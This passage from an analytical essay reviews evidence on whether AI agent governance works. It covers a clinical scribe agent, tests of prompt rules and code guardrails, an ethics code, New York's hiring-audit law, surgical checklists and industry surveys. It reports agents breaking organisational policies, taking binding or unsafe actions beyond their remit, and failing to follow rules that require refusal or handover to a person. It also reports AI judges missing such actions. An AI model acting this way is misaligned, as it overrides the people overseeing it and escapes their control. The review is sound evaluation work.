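### A governed clinical agent without a comparison group

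*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, April 2026), by contrast, covers an agent in daily use but has no ungoverned agent to compare it with. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to medical appointments and drafts updates to the patient's electronic record. Its maker, Canvas Medical, monitored user comments, technical failures and delays, cost, and scores on checklists written by clinicians. Engineers had to test each new version on 823 cases before releasing it.

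The monitoring led to specific changes. One clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to a different speech-recognition service. Such complaints fell to two. Users also couldn't stop a paused recording, a problem the checklists would never have revealed, so the team added new controls.

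Between September and December 2025, error reports fell from 78.6% to 30.0% of comments, and positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. But the whole period had only 107 comments, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. The comments also came from early adopters, who may not be typical users.

The checklist scores are more systematic, but little of their improvement seems to come from the governance process. The median score was 84.0% for the starting version and 83.3% after three further versions, which changed prompts, guardrails, data formats and the way the agent detects instructions. The next version used newer AI models, and the median rose to 94.7%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably contributed more than the changes to prompts and formats.

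The process confirmed that the new models did better on this job. It also let Canvas move simpler steps to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20–30% with no measurable loss of quality. It took 919 hours of clinicians' time and about $25,000 of computing. But the study can't show that the governance was "effective", as the paper claims, because it has no comparison, such as with similar clinics using the agent without this process. Canvas also funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

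A median score can also hide rare, serious errors. The paper lists "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation. One such error could matter more to a patient than several points on the median. The study doesn't report how many errors reached or harmed patients.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

Tests of single controls tend to produce clearer results. The simplest control is to tell the agent the rules. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke an organisation's policy in 286 of 300 risky cases without the rules, and in 122 with the rules in the prompt. Human reviewers checked the results. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a larger fall for Claude Sonnet 5, from more than 98% to about 13–15% of cases designed to provoke violations.

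These reductions are real, but they look more impressive than they are because the comparison is with agents that had never seen the rules. An agent that hasn't seen a rule will often break it, especially in a test designed around that rule. A company that already gives its agents written instructions shouldn't expect a similar improvement from adopting a framework.

The same text also worked much better on some models than on others. In the first of these studies, GPT-5.4 nano still broke the rules in 51 of 60 cases, compared with 15 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts contained general rules but left out facts the agent needed to apply them, a problem that better wording alone wouldn't solve. For example, a rule against sharing restricted files doesn't help much if the agent has no information about which files are restricted.

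*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) examined whether coding agents follow open-source projects' policies on AI-written contributions. A reminder, a quotation of the rule or one round of feedback raised compliance to 77–100% for rules about disclosing the use of AI or verifying the work, but none of the three worked well for rules that required the agent to refuse a task or hand it to a person. This is a bad sign for governance frameworks, many of which require agents to stop or hand over to a person when the stakes are high.

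*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents that buy goods under environmental rules and found that compliance also depended on managers' preferences, signals from other agents and urgent deadlines. A rule that works in a test without such pressures may fail when the prompt includes a deadline and a manager's preference for the cheapest supplier.

Software that blocks forbidden actions avoids some of these problems. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) compared agents with and without symbolic guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code. Without them, agents broke an enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the task. The guardrails made such violations impossible by design, so the more informative result is that they didn't reduce the agents' success at their tasks. Success was higher with the guardrails on all three benchmarks,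 though several of the gains could have been chance.

This is good evidence for enforcing rules in code where possible. But the count covers only requirements a program can check, such as a fixed limit on refunds. Software can't easily tell whether an agent has treated a customer fairly.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a smaller test of a similar idea, in which one agent could take only predefined types of action, with validation and confirmation steps. The restricted agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and took no unsafe actions, while the unrestricted agent completed 17 and took two unsafe actions. Even if the restrictions made no difference to safety, both unsafe actions would fall on the unrestricted side about one time in four. A person also helped the restricted agent in eight of the tasks.

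The way researchers count violations can affect the result as much as the control does. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) looked for cases in which an agent took a binding action too early. Agents running without gates did this in 60 of 540 runs, 58 of them in the airline tasks. Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases, but AI judges at the level of GPT-4.1 passed between 9 and 11 of those as acceptable. An outcome test that relied on such judges might find few failures with or without the control, which would make the control look unnecessary.

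### Why single controls don't add up to a framework

A company that adopts a framework uses many controls at once, and they can affect each other. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the effects of two measures used separately, and $E_{AB}$ is their effect together, the interaction between them is:

$$I = E_{AB} - (E_A + E_B)$$

If $I$ is zero, the separate effects can be added. Johnson and Naimi combined their procedure with a setting that made gpt-oss-120b reason for longer. In prior authorisation, the effects roughly added up, with each measure raising the average score by about 0.05 and the two together raising it by 0.099. In care management, the combination did worse than using neither, and the agent went from finishing three or four of the 25 cases to none. Two governance controls could interfere with each other in the same way, though longer reasoning isn't itself a governance control.

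In Yan's experiment, setting standing rules in advance protected people less than reviewing each action individually. Participants with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for those who reviewed every action. Having written rules may have made people less careful about the remaining requests, but the comparison can't establish this. The rules had already filtered out some actions, so the two groups weren't judging the same set.

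Standing rules did worse overall whether or not that explanation is right, and they still did worse when participants who joined after random assignment ended are excluded. Among the 94 people in the original sample, those with standing rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less of the overreach. Only 16 of the 94 had standing rules, so the plausible range is wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

A good result from testing a whole framework at once doesn't show which parts were responsible, so a company might keep 26 components when three would do. Johnson and Naimi partly avoided this problem by adding measures in stages, and other authors could do the same. But their tests still took place inside a prompt. Frameworks also cover who grants an agent its permissions, who reads the logs and who can switch it off, and testing those parts requires people working in an organisation.

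### A code of ethics for developers

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a governance document changes what people in software say they would do. The document was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body that first adopted a code in 1972. The association describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously tested whether it serves as one.

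The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each imagined joining a company as a lead developer and responded to 11 dilemmas, most based on real questions from an online forum for programmers. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

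The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

The study measured intentions rather than behaviour, and it had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard a general statement about strong ethical standards, so the test shows what the code added to that statement, not what it would add if people had heard nothing about ethics. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other fields did find fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that codes never work.

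Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case said they would build the software, while some of the others said they would. The researchers didn't control who knew about the scandal, so students who follow the news may have been more cautious to begin with. A low-cost experiment could compare showing staff what went wrong at another company with showing them a list of principles.

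Agents may seem more responsive to written rules than developers because the two groups were given different kinds of rules. The agent studies used precise rules that the systems hadn't seen, whereas the ACM code contains general principles that most developers would already recognise. Specific instructions also did better than general ones in Johnson and Naimi's prior-authorisation results. A framework that consists mainly of broad values may therefore resemble the ACM code more than it resembles the rules that changed agents' behaviour.

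### New York's audit law

New York City has tried one control, the outside audit, on real companies. Its Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

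*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on a study in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found that 18 employers had published an audit, 13 had published a notice, and only 11 had published both.

The data don't show that the roughly 95% of employers without an audit were breaking the law. An employer without an audit may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law because a person has the most influence over the decision. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have.

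The published results are reassuring but may be misleading. The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups, or scores them above the median. Only nine of the 386 ratios fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market fall below that level, and some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law doesn't require a particular result, but publishing a bad one could help somebody sue. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though perhaps for another reason.

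In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and the researchers found that missing data could change many of the results. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through a screening. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8, which is just acceptable. If another 20 applicants left the question about sex blank, and all were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would really be 40 out of 120 and the ratio about 0.67.

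The median measure has problems too. If an employer interviews only the top few candidates, it matters little whether equal shares of men and women score above the median. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audits are inadequate as evaluations of bias, even when a company has done everything the law requires.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement system and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring software to the city's information line never reached the department. Because the city relied on complaints to find violations, a low number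 of complaints did not show that companies were complying.

DLA Piper reports that DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, so enforcement may improve. Better enforcement would probably increase the number and accuracy of audits, but both are process measures. The law was meant to reduce discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that its design makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has gone up or down. One employer reported that it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York but continued to use it elsewhere. Whether this made its hiring fairer depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

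## Why outcome tests are slow and rare

Most organisations probably won't have a serious agent incident in any given year, whether or not they follow a framework. A test of whether a framework prevents incidents therefore has to cover many organisations, and researchers can estimate how many before they start.

### How many organisations a test needs

Suppose researchers follow two equal groups of organisations for a year, one with a framework and one without, and count how many in each group have at least one serious incident. A standard formula gives the size of each group:

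$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of organisations per group, $p_1$ is the share that would have an incident without the framework, and $p_2$ is the share that would have one with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. With these settings, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the framework makes none, and an 80% chance of detecting the assumed difference if it is real.

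| Yearly incidents without the framework | With it | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,207 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,313 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting a modest improvement takes very large groups. With a starting rate of 10%, a test would need about 71 organisations per group even if the framework eliminated incidents completely. A test would still be too small if it compared the 60 or so companies that gave IMDA feedback, all using its framework, with as many similar companies that didn't use it.

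Researchers can get by with fewer organisations if they count something more frequent, such as agent tasks. But tasks at the same company tend to go wrong together, because they share a model, a set of instructions and the same supervisors. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tasks by the "design effect":

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per company and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a company are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different companies) to 1 (identical). With 20 companies, 500 tasks each and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the design effect is about 26, so the 10,000 tasks are worth only about 385 independent ones. Johnson and Naimi's comparisons were much smaller than that.

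### Delay and neglect

Some of the evidence is missing only because the tests haven't had time to finish. Suppose authors publish ten frameworks a month and each test takes 18 months: three to recruit organisations, twelve to count incidents and three to analyse the results. (These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rate of publication.) After two years, only the first 60 of the 240 frameworks could have results, even if researchers started testing each one the day it came out. If they tested one in ten, six would have results.

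| Years since the first framework | Published | Old enough to have results | With results, if researchers test one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 60 | 6 |
| 3 | 360 | 180 | 18 |
| 5 | 600 | 420 | 42 |

In this example, 180 frameworks are always too new to have results. The number that are old enough but untested grows from 54 after two years to 378 after five. To measure neglect after two years, we should therefore divide the six tested frameworks by the 60 that are old enough, not by all 240. IMDA's framework is less than eleven months old, so its lack of an 18-month test isn't a sign of neglect.

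A test can start before the document it tests is finished. When the World Health Organization published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, hospitals were already collecting data to test the checklist based on them. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, reported the results in January 2009. The British government, by contrast, launched a security certificate called Cyber Essentials in June 2014 but didn't commission an impact evaluation until nine years later, in July 2023. The report, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), took about a year.

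### Two tests of the surgical checklist

The WHO checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Like a governance framework, it is a document meant to change how people do risky work.

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities such as Seattle, London and Manila and in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The team had planned a sample large enough to detect a 20% fall in complications, with the same 80% power and 5% significance level as above. They collected all the data within a year.

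Researchers who compare results before and after a change can't be sure that the change caused the difference. Haynes and colleagues decided against assigning the checklist to operating rooms at random because staff would have carried the new habits from one room to another. A company that tested a framework on one team but not the next would have the same problem. Haynes's team kept the study short to leave little time for unrelated improvements, and found similar results with and without an observer in the room. But the staff still knew about the project, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them, which is called the Hawthorne effect.

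The figures for individual hospitals make the cause harder to identify. The team recorded whether staff took six of the safety steps, such as counting the sponges and giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff took all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient received all six in either period, but complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. An auditor who counted only patients who received all six steps would have missed the improvement at both hospitals. At the second, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and most of the improvement was in wound infections, so that one step may explain much of it. At the first, the benefit may have come from better teamwork, which the team didn't measure, or from the Hawthorne effect.

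Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of the paper. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists from July 2010, which made it possible to test them under ordinary conditions. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

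The Ontario study was easily big enough to detect the same proportional fall in deaths as in the first study, which the formula above suggests would take about 8,000 patients per period. But it couldn't rule out a small benefit, so it doesn't prove that checklists don't save lives. Reliably detecting a fall from 0.71% to 0.65% would take nearly 300,000 procedures per period, and the study's margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

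The two studies also conflict less on deaths than their headlines suggest. In the four high-income hospitals of the WHO study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which wasn't statistically significant either. The conflicting results on complications are harder to explain, though Urbach and colleagues relied on routine hospital records, which can miss complications, and many of their patients had minor procedures.

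Later research hasn't settled the matter. A review of 25 studies states its conclusion in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that all 13 studies it reviewed used convenience samples, meaning whichever patients or hospitals were easiest to include.

### Adopting a framework only in part

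Ontario's hospitals may have adopted the checklist mainly on paper. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody standardised how they introduced it, and the province didn't require team training. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, also doubted the reported figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

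At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. Staff are more likely to skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference. If so, the result is weak evidence that full adoption works and partial adoption doesn't.

Partial adoption also means that a test needs many more organisations. Suppose a framework would halve the incident rate from 10% to 5%, but only half of the organisations that adopt it follow it. The rate for the whole group then falls only to 7.5%, and the test needs about 2,000 organisations per group instead of 432. If the result is disappointing, the framework might be useless or the organisations might not have followed it. Researchers can tell which is true only if they check what staff do, rather than ask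 for a copy of the policy.

### A security certificate and its insurance claims

Cyber Essentials may be the closest existing parallel to certification for agents. It requires five technical controls, including firewalls, limits on user access and timely security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. The higher level adds independent testing.

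Pye Tait Consulting report that, in insurance data for 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W gives a later figure in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, writing that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim, according to the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. She works for the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body behind the scheme. Neither source gives the number of claims behind its figure, which could be thousands or a few dozen.

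An insurance claim is a much better measure than a completed form, because it normally means that something went wrong and cost money. But careful firms are more likely to get certified. By early 2024 about 31,000 organisations had a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. In Pye Tait's surveys, certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate. The certified organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway.

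Selection can create a large difference in claims even if the certificate does nothing. Suppose 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, and 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are. Then 2.4% of certified firms and 8.4% of the rest make claims, so certified firms appear to make 71% fewer. These assumptions are fairly extreme, and the controls probably do prevent some attacks. But the insurance figures alone can't show how much of the 80% is due to the controls.

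A better comparison might use firms that had little choice about certification. In the survey, 35% of certified organisations said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. Researchers could compare these firms with similar ones whose contracts fell just outside the requirement. Any claims figures AIUC publishes for the agents it insures will have the same selection problem unless it also has data on how careful its customers were before certification.

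### Unreported incidents and withheld data

Pye Tait would ideally have compared the number of successful attacks, but used other measures because attacks can be infrequent and firms may not disclose them. The earlier *Cyber Essentials Process Evaluation* also noted that organisations that learn more about security notice more attacks, so a good scheme can appear to increase them.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose that a framework cuts the share of companies with an incident from 10% to 5%, while its new logs and reviews raise the chance that a company notices one from 40% to 80%. Then 4% of companies report an incident with or without the framework, and it seems to have achieved nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting events that come to light anyway, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, or by checking a sample of records in the same way at companies with and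 without the framework. The surgical studies counted deaths, which hospitals rarely fail to record.

Companies often can't judge the effect themselves. When Pye Tait asked certified organisations whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell.

Outsiders also struggle to get data. Pye Tait phoned 8,845 uncertified organisations to get 491 interviews, and one common reason for refusing was reluctance to discuss security with a third party. At that rate, finding 432 organisations for a comparison group would mean approaching about 7,800, and each of the 432 would then have to share its incident records for a year. Using insurance data avoids most of this work, but according to the process evaluation, insurers must be able and willing to provide it.

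### Who pays for a test

The process evaluation advised the government to budget at least £120,000 for an impact study based largely on surveys. A trial that followed hundreds of companies for a year would presumably cost far more. A vendor gets most of the commercial benefit of a framework from publishing it, so it has little reason to pay for a test, and even less to pay for a test of a competitor's framework. A bad result would help every other vendor as much as the one that paid, and a good result would promote the competitor.

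The WHO paid for the first study of its own checklist, while the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a public funder, paid for the Ontario study. Two studies don't prove that funding affects results, and the WHO deserves credit for running a test at all. But agent governance could use more funders with no framework of their own to defend. Governments that recommend frameworks and insurers that price agent risks would be sensible choices.

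When the organisations that adopt a framework are left to test it themselves, the published results tend to overstate its success. In Ontario, six of 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. About five would show a significant change in one direction or the other by chance alone. Urbach and colleagues point out that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. If only the six had written papers, the checklist would have looked very successful. A vendor's collection of customer success stories has the same weakness.

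### When the model changes during the test

Surgery changes slowly enough for a one-year study to be reasonably safe from unrelated trends, but AI models change much faster. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places agents in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with a human baseline. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). On 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*). An 18-month trial that began in March would have been less than half finished by then.

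The 100% came from an adapted setup. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference lies in the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning between requests. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar change for an earlier model. A trial that recorded only the model's name would miss such changes.

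Puzzle scores suggest that an agent's abilities, and so its mistakes, can change a great deal within one trial, though they don't measure how safely it handles invoices. A control written for an agent that gets lost halfway through a task may be useless for one that finishes and then starts on something nobody asked for. Johnson and Naimi's procedure helped some models and hindered others, which is a reason to expect the effects of governance to change as agents do.

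The before-and-after design of both surgical studies would therefore be a poor choice for agents, because a new model could arrive between the two periods. A concurrent comparison group largely solves this problem, provided both groups get new models on similar dates. The result is then an average across the models used during the trial, and readers still have to judge whether it applies to the next model. Rules about who may grant an agent access to a payment system will probably stay relevant longer than instructions written to correct a particular model's habits, so they are better candidates for a long trial.

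### What can be said for untested frameworks

Companies are already connecting agents to databases and payment systems. A manager deciding this week which permissions to grant them can't wait 18 months for a trial, and careful advice from people who have studied the problem is usually better than guesswork.

Some controls also have good evidence from before AI agents. Anne W writes that analysts at a forerunner of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. Those five became the Cyber Essentials controls. Pye Tait also cite a 2015 evaluation in which the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined. A framework can therefore recommend restricting an agent's access without a new trial each time.

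Shared terms and standards can save time too. In Pye Tait's survey, 48% of certified organisations said they saved time on security checks when a potential supplier had the basic certificate. But some certified suppliers said customers still sent them equally long questionnaires.

These arguments justify saying that a framework is its authors' best current advice, that a particular control blocks a particular kind of action, or that buyers and suppliers can use the same words for the same things. They don't justify saying that the framework as a whole reduces incidents, that a company at level 4 is safer than one at level 2, or that one framework is better than another. The engineering argument also applies much better to access limits than to human approval, which depends on how carefully people read.

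The case for publishing early is weaker when a government or a large customer makes a framework compulsory. Every company it covers then has to pay to comply, including those whose existing methods may be better. Untested advice can also do harm, as Yan's results on standing rules suggest.

Publishers can also release guidance now and test it as organisations adopt it. Urbach and colleagues noted that researchers could assign whole hospitals to a checklist at random, which avoids the problem of habits spreading between operating rooms. Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists at different times between June 2008 and September 2010. If the province had drawn the starting dates by lot, it would have had a randomised trial for little extra money. A company introducing a framework to 40 departments over a year could do the same. Every department would eventually get the framework, and those still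 waiting would serve as the comparison group.

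## Who adopts the frameworks and who cites them

A company might say it has adopted a governance framework when a lawyer there has read it, or when it has cut off an agent's access to the payment system. People use the word "adoption" for at least five different things:

| Kind of adoption | What has happened | Usual evidence | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Somebody responsible for AI knows the framework | Downloads, feedback, citations | A view on whether it is any good |
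| Endorsement | The company supports it in public | Signatures, press statements | Any commitment inside the company |
| Written policy | The company has put its requirements into internal rules | Policy documents | Staff who follow the rules |
| Certification | An outside body has confirmed that the company meets the requirements | Certificates | Good practice between audits |
| Changed decision | Somebody has handled an agent differently because of it | Refused permissions, delayed launches | Proof that the change was an improvement |

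A company doesn't have to go through these in order. An engineer who reads IMDA's guidance and removes an agent's write access has changed a decision, even if the company has no policy or certificate. A framework can reduce incidents only by changing what people do, so the last row matters most. It is also the hardest to measure, because a researcher must estimate what the company would have done without the framework.

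The other kinds are easier to count. The companies that sent IMDA feedback presumably knew its framework, but some may have written to object to it. Many organisations got Cyber Essentials certificates mainly to meet a government contract requirement, so the number of certificates may reflect what customers require more than how companies view security.

### Deloitte's 21%

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents, a figure that is often repeated. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders, from directors to board members, in 24 countries and six industries in August and September 2025. Half worked in IT, and 37% were in the United States.

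Deloitte prints the question it asked for most of its charts, but for the 21% it gives neither the question nor the possible answers. "Mature" may have been the top answer on a scale, in which case many of the other 79% could have had reasonable rules that they considered unfinished. The result would be much more worrying if the only choices were "mature" and "none".

The figure measures leaders' opinions of their own companies, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of adoption. A leader could be thinking of a written policy, a committee or a piece of software. Some leaders may not know which AI systems they have to govern. In one of the 15 interviews that accompanied the survey, an AI leader recalled finding out that the company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running.

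The figure also can't show whether companies have adopted the best-known agent frameworks, because the survey ended before OWASP published its list of agent risks in December 2025 and before IMDA launched its framework in January 2026. A company that answered "mature" must have relied on something else, such as its own rules or a general AI framework.

Deloitte presents the result under the heading "AI agents are scaling faster than the guardrails". Its summary supports this by comparing the 21% with the 74% of companies that expect to use agents at least moderately within two years. But that compares current governance with future use. At the time of the survey, only 23% used agents at least moderately and 52% used them minimally. The other 25% didn't use agents at all, so they didn't yet need a mature way to govern them.

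The 21% of companies with a mature governance model and the 23% currently using agents at least moderately may be different companies. If every company with a mature model was also using agents at least moderately, 91% of those users had one (21 divided by 23). If the two groups didn't overlap, none of the users did. Deloitte could presumably narrow this range by reporting the answers of the 23% separately, which would measure the governance gap much better than the published figures do.

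The sample is also unusual because every organisation in it already had at least one AI system in daily use, and Deloitte describes the group as on the leading edge of AI. Among companies in general, the share with a mature model for governing agents may well be lower than 21%, though a smaller share would have agents to govern, too.

### What a sponsor gains from a gap

Deloitte sells consulting services, and on the web page for its survey, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, it invites visitors to "Start your Agentic Journey with Deloitte". One of the report's main recommendations is to build governance before expanding the use of AI. A finding that four in five companies lack mature governance is better publicity for a firm that can help them build it than a finding that most companies were managing well.

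Governance software companies have the same incentive. In *The Six Levels of AI Maturity*, published by the vendor Credo AI, Sanders (2026) says most organisations find that expanding their use of AI requires oversight they haven't yet built. Readers can download a playbook with a self-assessment to find their gaps and build a 90-day roadmap, but a download shows awareness at most.

The 21% could still be accurate. Leaders involved in AI usually prefer to describe their company's governance as good, so the respondents' incentive was the opposite of the sponsor's. A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect the choice of questions, the standard for "mature" and the comparison in the headline. Here, the headline compared future use with present governance, which made the gap look much bigger than present figures for both would have.

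The sponsor's interest may also affect which results a survey leaves out. If the 21% applies to the whole sample, about 680 respondents reported a mature model and about 2,560 didn't. By the earlier formula, these groups are large enough to detect a fall in the yearly incident rate from 10% to 5%, but Deloitte doesn't report incidents for the two groups. Companies with mature governance might be more careful in other ways or notice more incidents, but comparing the groups would still give better evidence of whether governance works than the 21% does.

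The one claim about results in Deloitte's report is that companies whose senior leaders actively shape AI governance get "significantly greater business value" than those that leave it to technical teams. Deloitte gives no figure for the difference and doesn't explain how it measured value.

### What companies do with agents

Even the number of companies using agents is hard to measure. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) cites a quarterly KPMG survey of 130 American executives in which agent deployment rose from 11% at the start of 2025 to 42% in the third quarter, then fell to 26% in the fourth. KPMG attributes the fall to leaders moving from pilots to production-grade systems. If so, the fall may partly reflect a stricter definition, with some respondents no longer counting pilots as deployment.

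*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using AI in software development. It places each company on a scale from 0 to 5, based on the most advanced practice the company reported using in production. Seven companies were at level 1, where staff mainly use AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents do limited jobs such as reviewing code, and one was at level 3, where agents pass parts of a task to each other. None had reached level 4 or 5, where agents would produce or maintain whole software systems.

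This is also a maturity scale, but it measures nearly the opposite of what Deloitte asked about. A company moves up by giving agents more to do, so one that keeps its agents under tight control could be mature in Deloitte's sense and still be at level 1 here. Combining the two studies' maturity results would therefore confuse autonomy with control.

The interviews do describe decisions about agents. One company subject to safety regulation had built an experimental group of agents to assess risks, but safety-related use required documented limits on the system's behaviour, which nobody could provide. Another used AI to find product information but not to write embedded code, because the results were too difficult to review and debug. All four companies at level 2 required, at a minimum, that a person verify agents' work, and one required two people to review code.

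Many agent governance frameworks recommend this kind of caution, but these companies may not have got it from a framework. The practitioners mostly talked about unreliable output, confidential data and the difficulty of checking results. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues didn't measure whether any governance framework had influenced a decision. In the safety-regulated company, the requirement for documented limits seems to have come from the ordinary rules for safety-related tools. Human review is therefore not good evidence that companies are adopting agent frameworks, because they might have reviewed the output anyway.

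The study relies on what people said rather than on observation. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and four large companies had only one participant each. The study is better suited to explaining why companies hold agents back than to estimating how many do.

Public code provides more direct evidence than survey answers. Naik and colleagues cite two large studies that look for testing and other engineering practices in agent projects. One covers 39 software kits for building agents and 439 applications, and the other samples from 73,014 projects built with ten such kits. Scanning code can find a control that a survey respondent forgot or exaggerated. It usually can't show whether the developer added the control because of a governance framework, or whether a company that installs the software leaves the control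 on.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) used case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements to assess 35 agent deployments at real organisations, and placed all of them in the lowest band of its maturity model. The scoring makes a low result very likely, so the result may not reflect actual practice.

The CASE framework divides governance into four layers: controlling a single agent, managing interactions between agents, supporting the people who supervise them, and running the whole fleet. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 1, and any control without public documentation counts as missing. The overall score gives extra weight to the weakest layer:

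$$M = 0.6 \times m_{\min} + 0.4 \times \bar{m}$$

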